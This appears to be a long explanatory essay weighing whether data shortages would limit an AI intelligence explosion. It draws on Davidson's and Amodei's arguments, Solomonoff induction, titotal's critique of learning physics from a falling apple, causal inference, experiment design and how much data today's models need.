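Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who wrote its analysis of data bottlenecks, agrees with Reed that today's systems need a huge number of examples and that AI companies lack examples of most jobs. But he argues that the companies don't need to teach today's systems every job. They could first automate AI research, have the automated researchers find a far more efficient way of learning, and then collect data about everything else.

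He distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A shortage of *quantity* means a company has some examples of a task but needs more of the same. A shortage of *quality* means its examples show the task done less well than it would like. A shortage of *coverage*, which is mostly what Reed complains about, means it has no examples of some skill at all. For example, a company with thousands of finished financial spreadsheets may have nothing that shows how an analyst builds one.

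Davidson also expects progress in three phases. First, AI becomes as good as people at AI research. Next, in a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware. Finally, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

Davidson's claim that data won't prevent an intelligence explosion applies once the explosion has begun. He is much less confident about the period before it, when he thinks data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data showing good judgement about which experiments to run. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. So someone could accept Davidson's argument about the explosion and still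 think it is a long way off.

### Inside the data centre

AI companies have a big advantage in automating AI research because they already do that research themselves. If a model is bad at planning experiments, its developers can watch it plan real ones, find out what goes wrong and build practice tasks to fix the problem. This meets Reed's demand for real practice, at least for this one job. Reed told Transformer that AI research also includes skills such as running computing clusters the size of small cities and producing the chips inside them. A software explosion by definition doesn't need better chips, but somebody has to keep the clusters running.

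Davidson isn't worried about the quantity of data during the intelligence explosion, because better software gets the same ability from less data and computing power, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. He expects more trouble from the "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from the millions of blog posts, forum answers and programs people have written about it. When an AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about the new design.

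That matters because Davidson expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to learn much less efficiently than people do, and to make up for it with speed, knowledge and numbers. Such an AI could invent a technique and then be worse than a person at using it. It could write up the discovery for the next model to read, but a handful of papers would not replace those millions of posts and programs. It could also generate a large and varied set of worked examples, but that would take extra resources, and models trained purely on synthetic data currently often do worse than models also trained on some human work.

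The other difficulty is data quality. AI companies now improve their data largely by getting it from experts. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once an AI is better than every banker, it has to make better examples itself. It might think about a problem for longer than usual, reach a better answer, and train on that answer. It could also set itself problems with checkable answers, as AI already does in mathematics. Davidson thinks this will work because experts already write tasks that they can check but couldn't solve. However, he expects it to be harder than copying people.

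He suspects that much of the measured progress in AI algorithms came from better data. If so, and if better data becomes harder to make, forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive. But training data in many areas has been getting closer to the best human work for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

### Slower steps that still speed up

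Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, and he thinks it would still accelerate. In his example, AI without data problems would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

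This works only if the handicap stays about the same. The example leaves a lot of room for error, because the handicap would have to quadruple between the steps to cancel the acceleration. But if each step would otherwise be only 10% shorter than the last, a handicap that grew by about 11% per step would cancel the acceleration.

Davidson expects a constant handicap because neither step can draw on human experts, so their absence hurts both equally. That seems right for data quality but is less clear for new techniques, because the second replacement for the transformer may have even less in common with anything people have written about than the first did. But he also expects AI to get better at learning from little data, which would shrink this handicap over time.

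A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raised a harder problem for Davidson's plan, which relies on the intelligence explosion to make AI learn about as efficiently as people. Good judgement about which experiments to run has to keep up with a quickly changing field, and a researcher who needs a huge number of examples can't keep up. If that's right, AI might need human-like learning efficiency before progress could accelerate at all.

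Whether the steps get shorter also depends on what forecasters call *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. One estimate comes from computer vision, where the number of researchers doubled every 13 months and the computing power needed for a given performance halved every nine, giving an *r* of about 1.4 (13 divided by nine). If AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of them that the same hardware can run, then with an *r* of 1.4 each doubling takes about 18% less time than the one before. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes about 35% longer, so the intelligence explosion isn't sustained.

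Davidson says that some improvements to AI software work better in models trained with more computing power and data. With hardware fixed, this might halve *r*, and he grants that it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". He counts this as a shortage of computing power, not data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a related worry, that progress depends on experiments needing a lot of computing power, as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Treating the two shortages separately is reasonable, but Davidson could be right about data and a shortage of computing power could still prevent an explosion.

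His colleagues have also become more cautious. In *ForeWord* (2026), Forethought's newsletter, James Tillman revisits an earlier model of the explosion by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Tillman doesn't trust the estimate from computer vision, because at least half of the papers behind it seem to lean heavily on ideas from other fields. He "somewhat arbitrarily" chooses a central value of 1.0 for *r*, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

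Tillman also thinks there is less room for improvement than the earlier model assumed. Part of the earlier argument was that human brains are too large for the little experience they get, so a smaller network with more training could match them using less computing power. Tillman finds it odd that even a weakened version of this argument implies that a brain the size of a honeybee's would become about as intelligent as a person after 50,000 years of experience. In the model with his changes, three years of AI progress in one year is still somewhat likely, but ten years' worth is much less likely than before.

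### What carries over to other jobs

After the explosion, AI companies would have systems superb at AI research but untrained in the details of most other jobs. Davidson agrees with the common criticism that neural networks do badly outside what they were trained on, but thinks the critics are confusing a trained network with the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use that same ability to study string theory.

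If AI systems in a data centre find an algorithm that learns from few examples, Davidson expects the algorithm to be able to learn shipbuilding, even though no network trained in the data centre could build a ship.

Davidson also answers Reed's objection that learning methods need testing on varied real problems. Researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then test it on very different ones, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and government IT systems. They would add a few physical tasks and keep revising the algorithm until it did well on all of them. An AI company could do most of this work on its own premises.

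The distinction between networks and algorithms is sound, but Davidson needs an algorithm that works in a new field with little data. Two of his three examples show only that an algorithm can work in a new field when it has plenty. AlphaZero's algorithm moved from one board game to another, but it could generate unlimited practice games in both. The transformer moved to images and robots, but developers still had to collect a lot of data in each new field.

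Algorithms that learn from little data need good built-in guesses about what the answer will look like, and guesses that suit software may be wrong in a workshop. A program usually gives the same output for the same input, so an algorithm developed on software might test one machined part, see that it fits, and assume the rest will too. A machinist would know to measure several.

People do learn new fields from few examples, so human learning is Davidson's best case. But evolution selected that ability over a very long time on varied real problems, such as finding food, making tools and getting along with neighbours, which is the kind of selection Reed says is necessary. Human learning then carried over from the physical world to abstract subjects, whereas Davidson needs AI learning to carry over from abstract subjects to the physical world. He points out that evolution did not select for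 an algorithm that would work on other problems, while AI companies would deliberately look for one and could measure their progress. This advantage makes Reed's objection look more like a reason to include many physical tasks in the tests than a reason to think the tests would fail.

Davidson says he doesn't know whether training a network from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, but he expects some combination of other methods to work. One is *in-context learning*, where a model learns from the material in its current input without changing its stored parameters. Another is using AI to expand a little real data into a lot of synthetic data.

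### A thousand people with cameras

Even a very efficient learner needs some data about each job. Davidson estimates that if the whole world cooperated, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would give about 333 years of experience per job, more than eight 40-year careers. If there are 1,000 kinds of job, the project would need a million people, a large but plausible number.

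Still, 333 years in four-month pieces is different from eight careers. The recordings would capture rare events well, since a fault that a technician sees once in ten years would turn up about 33 times. But they would show few slow consequences, because no camera would follow a forester from planting a tree to felling it. Older records could fill some of these gaps. For skills specific to one position, Davidson says the AI would have to shadow the person who holds it, as an apprentice does, and this would take longer.

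Reed expects the recording to go much less smoothly. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the AI company would first need months of recordings. The first attempt to use them would fail, and people would need time to learn how to use the new kind of data. He thinks these delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI developers, warns that people who rush this work will "just produce slop". McIntyre is describing current methods, though, and Davidson's estimate assumes a learner that can use messy data as well as a person can.

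Davidson is more worried that firms will refuse to take part. A company's private data often protects it from competitors, and it would lose that protection if an AI trained on the data were sold to everyone. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson replies that the data would be worth so much to an AI company that it could pay a firm more than the firm's total expected profits, perhaps in shares in the AI company.

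Davidson also gives an example of how this could go wrong. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the firm that held out now has the only data the AI lacks, and takes $4 of it. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they made before, so no pair wants to sell without the third. A deal among all three isn't stable either, because an equal split gives each firm $3, and any of them could get $4 by holding out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

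He puts more hope in exclusive deals, where an AI company trains a model on one firm's data and only that firm can use it. Investors seem interested in something similar. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a start-up, Noeri, which has raised $110 million and wants to build powerful models that rely on the private data of separate organisations. Exclusive deals would slow learning, since the AI could not combine what it learned at different firms. Employees might also resist training their replacements. But once one firm in a competitive industry has automated its work, the others will find it hard not to do the same. Davidson guesses that in such industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. This argument is much weaker for public hospitals and armies, because they don't face competitors that could put them out of business.

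### What more intelligence can't speed up

Recording people at work only captures what people already know how to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers what would limit a very intelligent system that was trying to discover something new. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works ten to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". (It may fall short of superintelligence, since he doesn't require it to be *far* better than the best people.)

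Amodei thinks extra intelligence helps less and less when a project is short of something else, and he lists five things a project might be short of. He borrows the idea from economics, where the example is an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing from more pilots.

Many processes in the outside world happen at a fixed speed, as Kelly said of cells. Data may also be missing, as in Kelly's example of particle physics. Amodei's claim about that example is weaker, since he only doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Human laws and habits also cause delays, as with clinical trials, and no amount of intelligence can get around the laws of physics.

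He thinks intelligence can eventually work around several of these limits. It can't make mice age faster, but it might find a test on cells in a dish that replaces the mice. It could help build the accelerator that provides the missing data, or design faster clinical trials that are still lawful. So he expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first and less over time, though some will never disappear.

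Amodei's evidence comes from biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. One example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, which biologists now use to edit genes. He writes that scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it this way. The delay suggests a lack of insight, but the evidence is mixed, because biologists spent some of those years finding out by experiment what CRISPR did. If he is right about tools, though, a very capable AI could speed up data collection as well as make better use of the data.

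Amodei also thought AI would probably help build more powerful AI, but that the same diminishing returns would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. Davidson's argument suggests a reason to doubt this. AI research happens mostly on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to enrol in trials. Computing power is the main constraint, and the five limits matter much more once the AI turns to medicine or manufacturing.

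In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word. The following month, according to Fortune (2026), he said AI might reach this level in one to two years, but he was less sure how soon it would pay off economically. That uncertainty affects how much Anthropic spends on data centres, because even a slight miscalculation in timing could ruin the company.

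## What can be inferred from a few observations

Amodei counts missing data among the things that extra intelligence can't always make up for. Information theory gives one exact limit on this. If a learner starts with a set of equally likely hypotheses, n bits of data can single out at most one of 2 to the power of n of them. Thirty bits can therefore pick one hypothesis out of about a billion. Yudkowsky accepts the limit in *That Alien Message*, where he puts it in terms of a single bit, which can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. (A very surprising bit can rule out more, but surprising bits are rare.)

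A camera seems to supply far more than thirty bits. A 640 by 480 colour frame, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. A page of plain text takes roughly 24,000 bits, so the frame has room for about 300 pages. Einstein's equation for gravity fits on one line, and defining all its symbols would take far fewer than 300 pages. Going by these numbers alone, it isn't absurd to think that a few frames of a falling apple could point to general relativity.

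### Why raw bits are the wrong measure

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so many of the bits in a picture are redundant. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, the raw file of the Apollo 17 photograph of the whole Earth has 216 million bits. Compression that allows the picture to be restored exactly reduces this to 103 million. A low-quality JPEG, which discards fine detail, needs only 3.2 million. So the photograph contains at most 103 million bits of information, and much of that is probably detail and noise that few questions depend on.

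Repetition can also be useful, because without it the people in Yudkowsky's story couldn't have recognised the message as a picture. A perfectly compressed message would look like a series of coin tosses, and according to Centauri Dreams, a receiver who didn't know the compression method would have little hope of recovering the original.

Other bits are new but have no bearing on the question. If someone has three siblings, learning that the eldest is a brother and the next a sister doesn't help predict the sex of the third. titotal's example is a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which reveals no more than a toy camera would. Even in useful footage, each new frame soon adds less information. Three frames can show that an apple is speeding up, but once 20 frames have shown that its acceleration is constant, the 21st adds very little.

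Readers of the forum LessWrong have tried a small version of Yudkowsky's story. A contest organiser posted an unexplained file of ones and zeros and gave them two weeks to work out what had produced it. They needed two days, according to *alien message contest solution*. A short program had generated the file by repeatedly applying a simple rule to a list of numbers. So people can sometimes recover a short rule from raw bits, but these readers had help that Yudkowsky's characters lacked. The numbers were in a common computer format, and the readers knew that somebody had set them a solvable puzzle.

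### The best possible predictor

Yudkowsky says that his characters come nowhere near the theoretical limit on learning from data. He takes that limit from *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It gives each program a prior weight of one half to the power of its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. When new data arrives, it drops every program whose output disagrees with the data, then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with William of Ockham's preference for simple ones.

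Suppose someone walks down a street and sees houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that a program that counts upwards is 20 bits long, and one that prints 1 and then the prime numbers is 30 bits long. Both fit so far, but the counting program has 1,024 times the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to the next house being number 4. If it is number 5, the counting program is ruled out and the method relies on the longer one.

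Solomonoff proved that the method's total error is limited. Each time the method predicts the next bit, it gives some probability to the wrong answer. If the process has no randomness and the shortest program that produces its output is K bits long, these probabilities add up to at most K times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 K, even if the data never ends. For a shortest program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693.

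The reason is fairly simple. The correct program starts with a share of at least 2 to the power of minus K of the total weight. Whenever the method gives the right answer a probability of only one half, the programs that were wrong have half the weight. The method drops them, and the correct program's share doubles. Its share can't exceed 100%, so this can happen at most K times. (Smaller mistakes raise its share by less, and a similar limit on squared errors holds for processes that involve chance.)

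This guarantee covers only predictions about the data that the method is receiving. The *Treatise* gives the example of an endless series of copies of one picture that takes about a million bits to describe. The method may make hundreds of thousands of errors in the first copy but very few after that, because it only has to repeat what it has seen. It can then predict the series almost perfectly without knowing anything about the objects in the picture.

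Something similar could happen with the apple. The rule "things speed up downwards at a constant rate" predicts the next frame as well as Newton's or Einstein's theory does. Those theories gain an advantage when the data is more varied than three frames of an apple, because one set of laws is then shorter than separate rules for apples, tides and planets.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. General relativity is short in a language with the geometry of curved space built in, but in a language without it, the program must first define that geometry. Translating between two reasonable languages adds only a fixed number of bits, which matters little if the data goes on forever but could matter a lot after three frames.

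No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. The method depends on which programs will eventually print the data, but some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones. A computer could get closer to the right weights by running more programs for longer, but we would never know how close it was. A different method would not help, because any predictor with the same guarantee is also impossible to compute, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains.

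The *Treatise* treats the method as a gold standard, like perfect chess. No computer can calculate perfect chess either, yet programs play very well. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes a predictor that falls slightly short of the ideal. The predictor's extra error is small when averaged over all processes, with simple ones given more weight, but in the worst case it roughly doubles with each bit added to K.

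For example, a predictor could be excellent except after one very unusual opening sequence, when it guesses at random for a long time. The flaw would hardly affect its average performance, since the sequence almost never occurs, but it would be disastrous in a world that began with it. Any real superintelligence would also fall short of the ideal, so Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't show that it would learn quickly in a field very unlike those it trained on. Li and Teng suggest extra training data for rare but important tasks. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data with full efficiency.

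### The falling apple

titotal tested Yudkowsky's claim about the apple in 2023. A superintelligence could learn a lot from the frames, titotal agrees. It might work out from two frames that the apple is a solid object turning in three dimensions, and from a third that objects can accelerate.

Working out *why* the apple falls is much harder. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, so a learner that prefers simple explanations has little reason to start there.

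The spaceship example does support Yudkowsky's argument a little, though. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody in a small closed room could tell gravity from acceleration, and a machine that knew enough geometry might come up with the same idea. But someone watching a short video of the room couldn't tell them apart either.

A second apple in the picture wouldn't help either. Under Newton's law, the force between two objects is G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. Starting from rest, each moves about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, which is roughly a millionth of a pixel if the frame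 is a metre wide.

titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, and the apples would take about 30 hours to meet in empty space, rather than five days. The conclusion still stands, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls. The video would show two apples falling side by side without getting any closer, which looks like evidence *against* the idea that masses attract each other.

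Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s. He used a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and titotal remarks that nobody could do such an experiment by accident. The webcam also couldn't show how gravity weakens with distance, because near the ground gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height.

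titotal then reveals that the pictures of the apple and the grass in the post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Programs with much simpler rules can therefore produce a convincing apple, and a machine that had seen only the pictures would have to take those rules seriously.

This refutes the stronger claim that titotal reads into the passage, but Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration. titotal mentions this weaker reading but isn't impressed by it, arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's equations.

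The comparison is a bit unfair, because a machine with a good list of hypotheses can use it to choose what to test next, and a monkey can't. The list's usefulness depends on its length. If general relativity is one of a thousand equally likely ideas, ten bits of the right evidence could pick it out. If it is one of 2 to the power of 1,000, the machine would need at least 1,000 such bits, and it couldn't go through the list one by one. Yudkowsky doesn't say how long he thinks the list would be.

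### Built-in knowledge

A pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain raises a different objection in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*. Even if three frames contained enough information to imply the law of gravity, working it out might take too much computation.

The essay's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains everything needed to find the answer, but even 20 cities allow about 60 million billion round trips. Trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, but the essay goes too far in claiming that solving the problem would take that long. Mathematicians have used much cleverer methods to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. A problem can look hopeless until somebody finds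 a better method, and a superintelligence should be good at finding better methods.

Data can contain enough information to identify an answer that would still take too long to compute. For example, suppose a computer encrypts a long, ordinary text with a secret 128-bit key. The encrypted file contains more than enough information to identify the key, because only one key is likely to turn it back into sensible text. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If the cipher has no weakness that allows a shortcut, a machine that tried a billion billion keys each second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

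A learner can need less data and computation if it starts with the right *inductive bias*, the parts of its design that make it favour some explanations over others. For example, a convolutional neural network scans an image through a small sliding window, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of a picture.

The essay argues that inductive bias is another form of knowledge and, like other knowledge, has to come from somewhere. If someone set a new network's parameters at random and happened to get the exact values of a fully trained one, the network would know a great deal without having learned any of it. This is too unlikely to happen in practice, so knowledge has to come from a designer, from evolution or from earlier learning. A machine that deduced physics from an apple would either have much of this knowledge already or have to build it up step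 by step.

One commenter replied that human DNA takes up less than a gigabyte, so people can't be born with much built-in knowledge, and yet toddlers learn quickly. The computer scientist hadn't known the figure was so low, and answered that some of the information may be in the cell machinery needed to turn DNA into a person. Even so, the built-in knowledge would probably take up little space on a modern computer. That makes it more plausible that an AI could start with knowledge that is equally useful, although evolution needed an enormous number of lives to find ours.

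Another commenter mentioned how quickly AlphaZero mastered chess. The computer scientist answered a similar point about Go by saying that several million games count as a lot of processing. That's true, but a fast computer can do a lot of processing in an afternoon. The essay makes a good case for some limit on how quickly a system can learn from nothing, but it doesn't establish where that limit is, and its author admits to having no rigorous definition of "slow".

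Nobody is likely to build a superintelligence that starts from nothing. A real one would have read the physics textbooks, and titotal agrees that it would be much less constrained. The limits in this section matter more for questions that the textbooks don't answer, many of which are about what would happen if someone did something new.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose a glue factory has records of 1,000 batches, and workers added a powder to half of them. The glue set properly in 400 of the 500 batches with the powder (80%) and in 100 of the 500 without it (20%).

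Suppose a factory's records show that glue sets in 80% of batches made with a powder and 20% of batches made without it. The powder may cause the difference. But it may be that workers use the powder only on dry days, which are half of all days, and that glue sets 80% of the time in dry air and 20% of the time in damp air, with or without powder. If nobody recorded the weather, both explanations predict the same records, however many batches the factory makes.

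The two explanations predict different results if the manager orders the workers to use the powder every day: 80% of the batches will set if the powder works, but only 50% if the weather explains everything. The manager could find out which is right by adding powder to 100 batches chosen at random and seeing whether the number that set is closer to 80 or 50.

This problem is very general. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about what people observe, what would happen if they acted, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. According to the *causal hierarchy theorem*, for almost every causal system, knowing all the answers to one kind of question does not settle all questions of the next kind. Exceptions exist, but the probability that a randomly chosen system is one of them is zero.

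*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information about cause and effect can be missing from observations. In one family of systems with n variables, a description of everything an observer could see stays the same length however large n is. But describing the effects of interventions takes a number of bits that grows like n², even for someone with unlimited observations. With 100 variables, that would be on the order of 10,000 bits. This is a worst case, and fewer than 10,000 experiments could be enough, since one experiment can supply many bits. The paper gives this gap as one reason why training an AI to predict what it observes may not teach it what its actions would do.

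An intelligent observer can often get around the problem with other knowledge. Someone who knows the chemistry of the glue may be able to rule out any effect of the powder. The records might also show that the supplier ran out of powder for a month, so the workers did without it in all weathers. If the glue set as often as usual that month, the powder probably does nothing. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding such accidents in old records. But it would still have to assume that the shortage had nothing to do with the weather, and greater intelligence can't guarantee that somebody recorded a suitable accident.

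### Choosing the tests

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a workshop wants to find the lowest of 1,000 pressure settings at which a seal leaks, and knows that at least one of them will make it leak. Testing the settings in order from the bottom would take about 500 tests on average, and perhaps 999. Starting in the middle is much faster. If the seal leaks at setting 500, the answer is 500 or lower, and if it doesn't, the answer is higher. Each test halves the number of possibilities, and ten halvings can reduce 1,024 possibilities to one, so ten tests are enough.

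A learner that chooses its own tests also needs fewer examples than one that receives them at random. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) compares the two for this kind of threshold. To cut the error rate to one in a thousand, a passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1,000, while a learner that chooses its own tests needs a number proportional to the logarithm of 1,000, again something like ten. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that 11 well-chosen questions can replace 1,024 labelled examples.

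The saving depends on reliable tests and on knowing what sort of answer to look for. If each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, it provides only about 0.53 bits, and finding the threshold reliably takes at least 19 tests. If the seal leaks only at one setting in the middle, perhaps because the pump makes it vibrate there, halving doesn't work, because each test that finds no leak rules out only that setting. The workshop then needs hundreds of tests again, though an engineer who knows how seals fail might guess where to look.

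Good planning can also reduce the number of experiments needed to find out what causes what. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that finding all the causal relations among N variables can take N − 1 experiments if each experiment can randomise only one variable, but that log₂(N) + 1 are enough if each can randomise any number of them. For 64 variables, that means seven experiments instead of up to 63.

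The experimenter numbers and groups the variables as in the search for the contaminated vial, then randomises one group in each experiment. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables there is an experiment that randomises one and leaves the other alone. But each experiment can be a large trial with many repetitions. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that there are no feedback loops or hidden variables, so their result wouldn't apply to the glue factory, where nobody recorded the weather.

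The plan with the fewest tests isn't always the fastest. If each test of a seal takes a month, the ten tests take ten months, because the workshop can't choose the next setting until it has the previous result. It could instead test 31 evenly spaced settings at once, which narrows the answer to about 32 settings, and then test up to 31 of those. This takes at most 62 seals and two months. With 999 seals, it could finish in one month. A superintelligence could plan any of these in an instant, but it would still have to wait at least a month for the answer, unless it found a quicker test or already knew enough about seals to skip the test.

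## How much data today's AI systems need to learn

Today's AI systems need far more text than people do to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would be right for a model trained on 200 trillion.

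Models also need a lot of data to learn new skills. Patel says that AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. Some, for example, specialise in turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

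AI can be useful despite this inefficiency. Reading all the public code on GitHub would take a human programmer too long to be practical, but a company can train a model on it quickly and then run the model in billions of sessions. The inefficiency matters more for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, since developers can't prepare a model for each of them in advance.

### What people start with

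One objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution trained people before they were born. Patel replies that the human genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained network, since leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process, including the objectives that guide it.

Still, prior knowledge can greatly reduce the practice needed to learn a task. In a 2018 study by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the game's objects so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and keys, they took more than 20 minutes. Some of the human advantage therefore comes from what people already know, all of which a network that starts from random settings has to learn.

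People also learn from their senses, which Patel estimates would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. With 10 to 100 billion tokens for the person and 10 to 100 trillion for the model, the ratio of the model's data to the person's falls to between 100 and 10,000. But he points out that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who sign and read also take in far fewer than 200 million words.

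The abilities of blind and deaf people are good evidence against the idea that people are clever because they see so much. They are weaker evidence about experience in general, because blind and deaf people still handle objects, move around and find out what their actions do. A model trained only on text can't act and observe the results. A toddler who knocks over a cup is running a crude experiment, and may learn more from it than from a thousand sentences about cups.

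Another objection is that Patel should compare how an educated person and a trained model learn something new, which would be fairer than comparing their whole educations. A trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, which is called in-context learning.

However, models need a lot of data before they can learn this way. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which networks developed the mechanisms this requires only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. A model also loses what it has learned in context when the session ends, unless it has saved notes or its developers train it on the material.

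### Would a bigger model need less data?

The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps people need less data than models do because their brains are bigger.

Patel answers with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

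L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

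Small differences in loss can matter a lot. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI's models went from a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, they produced one groundbreaking result after another on open problems in mathematics. (Researchers measure loss on different scales and texts, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones below.)

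Training takes computing power roughly proportional to N × D. A model is *compute-optimal* if no other combination of N and D would give a lower loss for the same computing power. For such a model, increasing N by 1% and reducing D by 1% barely changes the loss. The extra parameters reduce the size term by 0.34%, and the smaller dataset increases the data term by 0.28%. These changes cancel out if the size term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term.

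If the model were infinitely large, the size term would disappear, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total loss. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel gives the factor as about 10. By the same formula, using 20 times as many parameters, about as many as the brain has connections, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 4.5.

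But AI companies usually train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter with a current practice of around 2,000. A model trained on 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text has little to gain from more text, and its small size causes about three quarters of its avoidable loss. By the formula, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 140 times less data. So size could explain more of the gap than Patel allows, but dividing the 50,000-fold gap by 140 still leaves a factor of about 360.

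The formula is also unreliable when data is scarce. Because N and D appear in separate terms, it predicts that cutting the data will raise the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the text many times, and found that cutting the data raised the loss more in larger models. This suggests that making a model larger reduces its need for data by less than the formula predicts, which supports Patel. But their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and nobody has tested a model the size of a brain on only as many words as a person encounters.

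### Training on less text

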